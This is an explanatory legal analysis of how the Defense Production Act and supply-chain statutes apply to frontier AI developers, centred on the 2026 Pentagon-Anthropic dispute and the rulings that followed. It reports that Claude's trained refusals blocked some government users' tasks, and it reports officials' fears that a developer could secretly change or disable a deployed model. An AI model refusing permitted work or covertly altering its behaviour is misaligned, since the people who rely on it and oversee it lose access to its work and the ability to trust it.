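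The companies asked for changes but did not oppose the reporting requirement itself. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted Commerce to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it for a single stated purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for the reports to be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

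Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the quarterly reports never began.

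The repeal removed an instruction to use section 705 on AI companies. The power comes from Congress, and a 2012 executive order had already delegated it to Commerce. A later administration could probably send another survey without a new law, as long as section 705 was still in force.

### Did section 705 permit this?

Critics objected soon after Biden signed the order. Senator Mike Rounds said "there's not a national emergency" on AI (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, 2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposed rule an abuse of the Act and warned that it could stifle innovation and expose business secrets. Others argued that the Act exists to increase production, so the government could not use it to restrict a technology.

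The argument about emergencies fails because Section 705 does not mention them. The section's test is whether the information is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure in peacetime. Bullock and colleagues make the same point and consider both main public objections legally dubious.

The argument about production is more serious, because section 705 ties the information to the rest of the Act. Commerce answered it by describing its questions as a study of the industrial base. It said makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know who could supply large models, whether those models were reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Bullock and colleagues add that safety testing is as much a part of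 manufacturing as molding the parts. They cite a 2018 study of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain, carried out by Commerce under section 705, that included more than ten pages on spending for physical and cyber security.

This defense works well for questions about clusters and stolen weights. It fits less well with Buchanan's statement in January 2024 that companies needed to "meet that bar" of safety before releasing a system to the public. A critic could fairly say that he sounded like a safety regulator. But section 4.2 did not require models to meet a safety standard. A company whose model did very badly in its red-team tests had to report the results but could still release the model, so the government was not restricting anything, whatever its motive for asking.

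The proposed reports would have continued indefinitely, whereas earlier studies described an industry at one moment. Critics could have made more of this difference. The power to require "reports and the keeping of such records" seems broad enough for repeated demands, and the sentence from 2003 says that the power "includes" industry studies, which implies that it covers other things too. But the statute also requires the scope and purpose of an inquiry to be defined before it starts, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets officials add subjects as they go. Commerce could probably have fixed this by defining the scope and purpose separately for each round of questions.

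Defenders also have to answer an objection that President George H. W. Bush raised in 1992, when he signed a renewal of the Act. He said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" on American business owners and workers. His remark did not change the statute, and Congress expressly authorized industry studies in 2003, but it shows that unease about this power is older than the argument over AI.

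No court appears to have settled whether the Act authorized these reporting requirements. Bullock thought that only a company required to report would likely have standing to sue, and the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Based on the Act's text, the government had the stronger argument on the survey, and a good but less certain argument on the permanent rule.

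### What developers must report in late 2026

The Trump administration does not appear to have revived mandatory reports under section 705, and has instead asked for voluntary cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed officials who had until then opposed new safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

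In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to share their most capable models with the government before release. A draft had reportedly allowed up to 90 days of access. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump worried that this would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and the signed order allows 30 days. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

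Under Biden's order, the government compelled companies to write reports but did not ask for the models themselves. It does ask for them under Trump's order, though companies may decline. If a developer agrees, officials can test its model themselves and may learn more than they would from any report.

States have gone further in imposing legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety plans and send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. New York's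 RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but its duties begin only in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to give advance notice of training runs or disclose the location of computing clusters, which were the parts of the federal scheme most useful for directing industry.

The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, after Republicans in Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice and Commerce Departments and other agencies to act against them (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the agencies would need help from the courts or Congress.

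Congress has not passed a general reporting law for frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to give the Energy Department information for a testing program and forbid them to release a model without taking part. A law of this kind would settle most of the argument over section 705, because Congress would have authorized the reports directly.

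### What reports are worth to a government that wants more

A government needs to know what a company has before giving it orders. Reports on clusters would show which data centers are large enough for a military project and who controls them. Reports on training would show when those data centers will be busy. For example, if the Air Force wanted 4,000 chips in June, it could approach the developer whose training run ends in May. Reports on weights would list everyone who holds a copy, and red-team results might show which model is best at breaking into computers.

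The same reports would make it harder for a company to refuse a government contract. Under Title I the president can make a company accept a contract only after finding it capable of the work, and a developer that has reported a cluster of 100,000 chips cannot easily claim that it lacks capacity. Commerce hinted at this connection in its 2024 proposal, when it wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that large models "are available to the defense industrial base". It mainly meant stimulating and supporting development, but the government could use the information equally well to support an order.

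A duty to report does not allow officials to use a model, change its usage policy, retrain it or stop the next training run. They would need a contract or a separate power, such as Title I, to do any of these things.

It is less clear whether the government could demand a model's weights. Biden's order did not require companies to hand them over, but section 705 covers "information", and weights are numbers. An aggressive government lawyer might therefore argue that officials could demand a copy to study the model. The company would reply that demanding its most valuable product is a seizure rather than an inquiry, and that the government can study the industrial base without owning what the industry makes. The company's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on the question.

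Reports also go out of date. Whatever Commerce learned in early 2024 is of little use for understanding the clusters and models of late 2026, and without a continuing duty to report, Commerce would have to ask again. Biden's use of the Act still matters as a legal precedent. Rozenshtein points out that the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, though it does not make every later demand lawful.

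## Could the Act force a company to drop its usage limits or retrain a model?

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) clearly lets the government buy ahead of other customers. It is much less clear whether the government can also decide what a company must sell. No court has ruled on that question for an AI model, and the answer probably depends on how much the government asks for.

Most demands the government might make of an AI company fall into three types. A priority order would give the government the model the company already sells, on the usual terms, before other customers. An unrestricted-use order would give it the same model without the usage policy. A retraining order would require the company to change the model itself so that it stopped refusing certain requests. For a truck maker, the equivalent orders would be to deliver the government's trucks first, to drop a contract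 clause against mounting guns on them, and to remove their speed limiters.

A company's usage policy is separate from its model's training. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in Anthropic's commercial model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. National security agencies use separate models called Claude Gov, whose monitoring software cannot intervene and does not show its results to Anthropic. The court found that the usage policy that applied to the Pentagon was "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

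An unrestricted-use order would therefore remove some terms from a contract without changing the model. The Pentagon might then find that the model still refused some requests because of its training, and ask for a retraining order.

### The two questions that matter most

Rozenshtein reduces the statutory dispute to two questions: whether the Act lets the government demand a product that the company does not make, and whether the government is demanding a new product or an existing one on different terms.

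The government may need to win only one of these arguments, either that the Act covers new products or that a model without limits is an existing product. To win on the statute, the company would normally have to show both that such a model is new and that the Act does not cover new products.

Section 101 lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone the president finds capable of performing them. To defend an order for a new product, the government would first argue from this text that a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security seem to read the Act this way on their websites.

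James Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, found the law less clear. Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, noted that section 101 refers to performance "under" contracts or orders, which could mean that the government may only reprioritize existing contracts or place new orders within them. The Commerce Department's rules do not settle this, because they require companies to accept new orders but by default let them reject an order for an item they do not supply. Baker concluded that if Congress wanted to make companies supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

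During the pandemic, officials and companies handled this question case by case, which left it unsettled. General Motors and Ford did not ordinarily make ventilators, so they partnered with companies that did. Merck made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under license. These arrangements show that a manufacturer can switch products quickly with help, but not whether it could have refused.

### Priority access to an existing model

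The government would almost certainly win a dispute over a priority order. The Defense Department puts priority ratings on about 300,000 contracts a year, by Baker's count, and Rozenshtein notes that the power regularly covers software and information technology services. Applying it to computing time for a language model would not extend it much. Bullock and colleagues mention a proposal to use priority ratings to secure cloud computing for the government in a crisis.

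A developer with no federal contracts would probably have a stronger case if it argued about capacity and delivery dates than if it used Baker's point about the word "under" to argue that the government has no existing contract to prioritize. That reading would leave the power to require "acceptance" with very little effect, since a company has already accepted the contracts it has signed.

A priority order also does not override a company's usage policy, because the rules let the company reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer worried about autonomous weapons could serve the Air Force first and still forbid it to use the model in such weapons.

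### The same model without usage limits

The government would argue that changing the contract does not make the model a different product, because its weights and abilities stay the same. The court's finding that the policy was purely contractual supports this argument, although the court was not ruling on a DPA order. Anthropic's practice also supports it, since by January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. A seller who can loosen a restriction for one buyer will have trouble convincing a judge that the restriction is part of the product.

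Anthropic could reply that the government is demanding a service the company does not sell, because the limits are part of what defines the service. Its terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so it had never offered the Pentagon a model without those two limits.

If the government used a rated order, the company would have a reason to reject it whether its usage limits are part of the product or only terms of sale. In the first case the company does not supply the item ordered, and in the second the buyer is refusing to meet the company's regular terms of sale. The government could object that terms that vary by customer are hardly "regular", and the company would answer that these two limits never changed. Commerce would have to override the company's grounds for rejection to avoid this argument, which its rules allow it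 to do.

The government could also use the Act's allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate. Baker calls this wording broad "if not breathtaking". A president could try to make removing usage limits one of those conditions.

The company would have several answers:

- To allocate something is to decide who gets how much of it. The conditions could then cover quantities, dates and recipients without covering what a customer may do with the service afterwards.
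- Presidents have hardly used the power since the Korean War, so, as Baker notes, nobody has had occasion to test what "conditions" means.
- The clause lacks the phrase "notwithstanding any other law", which Congress usually includes when it wants one statute to override others. An order to drop the ban on mass surveillance would probably not legalize surveillance that another statute forbids.

The last answer would not protect the usage policy, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. It would matter if officials tried to treat a DPA order as permission to do something otherwise illegal.

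Lawyers disagree about who would win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause "arguably tilts in the government's direction", while Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that a DPA order against Anthropic seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law" and expected the government to lose. Dodge was talking about possible orders in general, including one to adapt the model, which may explain some of the difference. If an order demanded only unrestricted use, the Act's text would help the government and its history would help the company, but neither seems strong enough to make the result predictable.

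A judge might also worry about the government's reading because, if "conditions" lets one president remove a developer's safety terms, it would seem to let the next president impose some. Bullock and colleagues considered using the same clause to allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met federal licensing requirements. They called this "an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I".

### A retrained model

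A retraining order would be the hardest to defend, because a model with different weights and behavior looks much more like a new product. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue that safety training shapes how a model reasons and cannot be removed like a filter. They write that taking it out would produce "a fundamentally different system" that would be unpredictable in settings such as targeting.

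The government could still argue that the Act covers retraining. The Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology items, and Rozenshtein notes that officials could describe retraining that way. They could also describe it as more of a service that Anthropic already performs, since the company adapts its models for government customers. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security work. In 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable there.

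This argument would be stronger for small changes than for large ones. If a developer already sells a version that discusses dangerous diseases with government scientists, an order to extend it to a second health agency would require little new work. But an order to produce a model that selects human targets without supervision would require something the developer has never built and considers unreliable. A court could allow the first order and block the second without deciding whether retraining in general creates a new product.

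Setting a price would also be difficult, because there are no comparable sales of models with their refusals removed. According to Baker, the Act does not require a company to accept less than fair market value, but officials have no clear way to set that value in an emergency.

It is also unclear who would pay if the retrained model caused an accident. Section 707 protects companies from "damages or penalties" that result from obeying an order under the Act. Baker thinks this covers claims for broken contracts but not tort claims, such as lawsuits by people injured in an accident, because courts expect Congress to be explicit when it displaces state tort law. A company could argue that "damages" covers both. Until a court decided, the developer might have to build a model it thought unsafe and also face lawsuits from people the model hurt.

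### Would the courts read the Act narrowly?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law allows the regulation of imports but does not mention tariffs.

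The DPA is a better statute for the government because Congress explicitly wrote it to direct companies. The major questions doctrine would therefore give a company almost no protection against a priority order. Rozenshtein expects the doctrine to matter more the further a demand goes beyond priority access to existing products. The government could argue that one contract with one company is not a major question. The company would ask the court to consider the whole power being claimed, since a president who can order a company to redesign a language model can presumably also order the redesign of a car or a telephone.

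*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) limits what the president can do if the DPA doesn't provide enough authority. During the Korean War, President Truman had the government seize steel mills to prevent a strike, without using the requisition procedure then in the DPA. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

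Lee and colleagues think an order to remove a model's safety controls would raise questions under *Youngstown*. A president would cite Title I to argue that Congress had authorized the order, which would put the president in a strong position under that case. The company would answer that Title I does not cover retraining, and that Congress let the power to requisition property lapse the year after *Youngstown*. In practice, this is the same argument about what the statute covers. *Youngstown* mainly prevents a president who loses that argument from relying on the role of commander in chief instead.

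The free-speech argument depends less on the DPA's wording. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws on how social media platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. A developer could argue that training a model to refuse certain requests involves similar choices, and that a retraining order would therefore make the company express values it rejects.

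Several justices in *Moody* doubted how far this protection extends, and some scholars deny that training a model is speech at all. A government lawyer could add that a model sorting drone footage inside a classified network expresses nothing on its developer's behalf, and that the military officers using it would not mistake its output for the developer's opinions. This reply seems strong for targeting software but weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about politics or ethics, where the developer's choices resemble an editor's. The free-speech argument is also weaker for a company resisting an unrestricted-use order, because a ban on certain uses regulates what the customer does.

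Anthropic's court victory in August 2026 did not settle most of these questions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and treated Anthropic's explanations of its usage limits as protected speech. It did not decide the company's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. A developer may therefore tell the public why it objects to retraining a model, but no court has held that the training itself is protected.

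Baker expects companies to try other arguments, including that an order serves no national defense purpose, amounts to an unreasonable search, or violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and fair procedure. Baker also lists desuetude, the idea that a law loses its force through disuse, but that would be hard to argue about a statute that Congress has renewed more than 50 times.

### The Apple comparison

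The closest precedent for a retraining order comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Apple objected to building something that would weaken its own product, an objection a developer could also make to removing a model's refusals. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In one of the cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that the government wanted an authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI dropped its best-known case, over a phone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California, after it found another way to unlock it.

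The DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis than the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and contains no power of its own to make a company produce anything. Title I expressly authorizes the president to require companies to accept and perform contracts, though a judge would have to decide how far that authority extends. Rozenshtein still thinks the Apple cases are a warning to the government, because even under a stronger statute judges may hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Apple also argued that forcing it to write code would compel speech, but the cases ended without a ruling on that point.

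### How a company would resist

A company that received a rated order for an unrestricted or retrained model could first reject it in writing on one of the permitted grounds. A prosecutor would have difficulty showing that the company willfully broke the rules by using a ground they allow. But Commerce could override the rejection, and managers who still refused would then risk prosecution.

The company's safer course would then be to comply under protest and ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, as Bullock expected Anthropic to do. Section 706 of the Act lets federal district courts hear such disputes and issue injunctions. Under Section 707, if the company delayed a bank's work in the meantime to serve the Pentagon, the bank could not recover damages for the delay, even if a judge later found the order invalid.

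Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's other measures gives a rough idea of the timing.

| Step | Likely time | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the order | Up to 10 or 15 working days; hours in an emergency | Commerce overrides the rejection |
| Seek a temporary restraining order | Sometimes days | The government uses the model before the judge rules |
| Seek a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends | Two weeks or more; Anthropic sued on March 9 and had a hearing on March 24 | The judge defers to the military's view of what it needs |
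| Obtain a final ruling | Months; Anthropic's came on August 27 | An appeal prolongs the uncertainty |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred federal agencies from carrying out the measures Anthropic had challenged while the case continued. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported that the judge had said at the March hearing that the government's conduct "looks like an attempt to cripple Anthropic". A judge might be less sympathetic to a company fighting a properly documented DPA order, since the company could not point to a public campaign of punishment.

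To get a court to block an order temporarily, a company usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm a later ruling couldn't repair. A company challenging a priority order would fail this test in most cases, because money can make up for lost computing time. A retraining order would give the judge more time, since the work might take weeks and the company could ask for a ruling before delivering anything.

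Speed would matter most for an unrestricted-use order. The company could comply in an afternoon by signing a new contract, and the government could start using the model at once. A judge could restore the old terms a week later but could not undo a strike or erase what an agency had learned from surveillance. If the model ran on government systems, as Claude Gov did, the company might not know whether a strike or surveillance had taken place, which would make the harm harder to prove.

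Going to court can hurt a company even if it wins. Baker warns that litigation can expose trade secrets and technical milestones, perhaps through comments to the press rather than in court. Officials could also use export controls to stop a developer that defeated a DPA order from selling its newest model abroad. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

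## What happened when the Pentagon threatened AI companies with the Act?

Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic on February 24, 2026, and the company refused their demand two days later. The Pentagon never placed a DPA order with Anthropic, and the government instead punished the company under procurement law.

### From contract to ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and at first the relationship went well. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found no indication in the government's records that the department had identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before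 the dispute.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its limits but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

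Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of January 9, 2026 made the department's position much harder to negotiate, because exempting Anthropic would now have meant making an exception to a general rule.

Distrust grew after American forces used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials believed that Anthropic had afterwards raised concerns with Palantir about this use. Amodei denied this and told the department that Anthropic had no objection, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

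Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the DPA to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

The two threats were inconsistent, because one would have expelled Anthropic from defense work and the other would have forced the company to do it. The Pentagon had reason to hesitate before expelling Anthropic, because Claude was then the only AI model that the military used for its most sensitive work. A defense official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now".

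It was also unclear what a DPA order would have demanded. According to the account of the meeting that the court accepted, Hegseth spoke of removing restrictions on use. The senior official who spoke to Axios described forcing Anthropic to adapt the model itself, which would have been harder to defend in court.

### The refusal and the switch to a designation

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

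At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He also said that no business that worked with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Neither post mentioned the DPA.

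Both posts still assumed that Anthropic would keep working during the phase-out. Hegseth said the company would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. This was the closest the government came to compulsion. Nobody found out whether the company had a legal duty to comply, because Amodei had already offered to help with a transition. Anthropic later told a court that the government was contradicting itself by demanding the company's services while forbidding other contractors to use them, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

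The designation was probably easier to carry out than a DPA order, which would have left the military dependent on a company it distrusted and forced the government to defend an untested reading of the Act. The secretary mainly has to sign a written determination to designate a supplier, and judges tend to defer to such decisions when they concern national security. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

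### What the two statutes require

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It rested on two statutes, and the government and the courts have treated the designation under each as separate. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through foreign-made technology. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth acted under it as head of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

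Both statutes require the secretary to determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The statutes define that risk differently, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explain. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews many agency decisions.

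| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products, and the information on them |
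| Main safeguard | The secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered | The supplier must get notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where Anthropic had to sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

A designation bars a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for the systems concerned, but it does not fine the supplier or force it to sell anything. In early March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to add the ban to contracts with defense companies.

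The legal effect is narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude both in targeting software it is building for the Air Force and in its marketing department. Section 3252 could force it to remove Claude from the targeting software but not from marketing. Hegseth's post would have covered both. Government lawyers conceded in court that no statute allowed such a broad boycott, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

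The measures worried customers who had nothing to do with weapons. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other department-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government offered no figures of its own but pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Judge Rita Lin of the California court gave that growth little weight because an injunction had blocked most of the measures by then.

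### The arguments for the government and the company

The government mainly argued that a military cannot rely on a supplier that might withhold a tool during an operation. In a memorandum dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior if the company felt that someone had crossed its limits. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.

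This concern applies even if no one at Anthropic wishes the military harm, since a sincere supplier with firm principles might be more likely than a cynical one to refuse at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that judges should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

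Another argument is that elected officials should decide whether and how the military uses autonomous weapons. Voters can remove a president who misuses them, and Congress can forbid them, but neither can remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic could answer that refusing a particular use leaves the Pentagon free to find another seller.

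Anthropic said the government was punishing it for disagreeing. The department could have stopped buying Claude, and the company had offered to help it do so. Anthropic also said it could not change or shut down a model already running on military systems. Each new version had to pass the department's own tests before anyone used it. In *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Metz reported the company's warning that the same principle affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

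The evidence did not support the government's fear of a remote shutdown. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on March 17 but dropped it from another a week later, and government lawyers then said that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They argued instead that Anthropic trains each new Claude model and could hide a change in a future version that the department might not detect. This worry is more serious, because testing can miss things, but the government conceded that it applied to any opaque AI model. To single out Anthropic, the government had to show that the company was less trustworthy than its competitors.

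### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252. She did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered the other designation.

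Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went against the government on nearly every claim. On the free speech claim, she asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions and whether officials would have done the same without it. Michael's memorandum said the risk had increased when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology as well as its contract terms. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

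Government lawyers replied that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin found this hard to reconcile with their filings, which described a fear that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. On that theory, signing the contract would not have removed the risk. At a hearing, one of the lawyers would not say whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

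Lin also used the DPA threat as evidence. She reasoned that invoking the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, which was inconsistent with calling it a danger a few days later. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because an official could want Claude badly and still think it risky to depend on a supplier who might withhold it. An order removing the company's limits would have dealt with both concerns. Michael's email of March 4, the day after the designation, is stronger evidence. He told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials rarely negotiate with a company they believe may sabotage their weapons.

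Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking by adversaries, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped important steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, prepared it instead. He did so one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

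Anthropic also won its constitutional due process claim, because officials had barred it from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. The company lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. Lin stressed throughout that the department may choose its own AI suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

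### The D.C. Circuit sides with the government

Lin's injunction did not cover the designation under section 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Through the summer, one designation was blocked and the other remained in force, so defense contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the department.

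At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to favor the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". On September 25, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation in a 2-1 decision.

The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority held that to manipulate something can mean to control it skillfully, and that to "deny" a function means to decline to allow it. Under this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product to deny some of its functions. The developer's good intentions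 are no defense, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The D.C. Circuit found ample support for the department's fear. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. Lin had considered one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and reached a different conclusion because Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

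The majority gave more weight than Lin did to future models. It accepted that Anthropic could not access a model already in use, but wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, also reports that the majority did not require milder measures. It held that Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic and did not have to examine every contractor's every use of Claude.

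The court also rejected the company's complaint about procedure. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it had received the March 3 determination only on March 19. The majority considered any error harmless, because Anthropic had then been able to respond and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. But a secretary who has publicly called a decision final is unlikely to reverse it, so his refusal is weak evidence of what an earlier hearing could have achieved.

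The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that its refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, and the department had still given it a contract. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and they acted only after the talks broke down.

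Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not decide the free-speech question. She pointed out that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and concluded that the phrase covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

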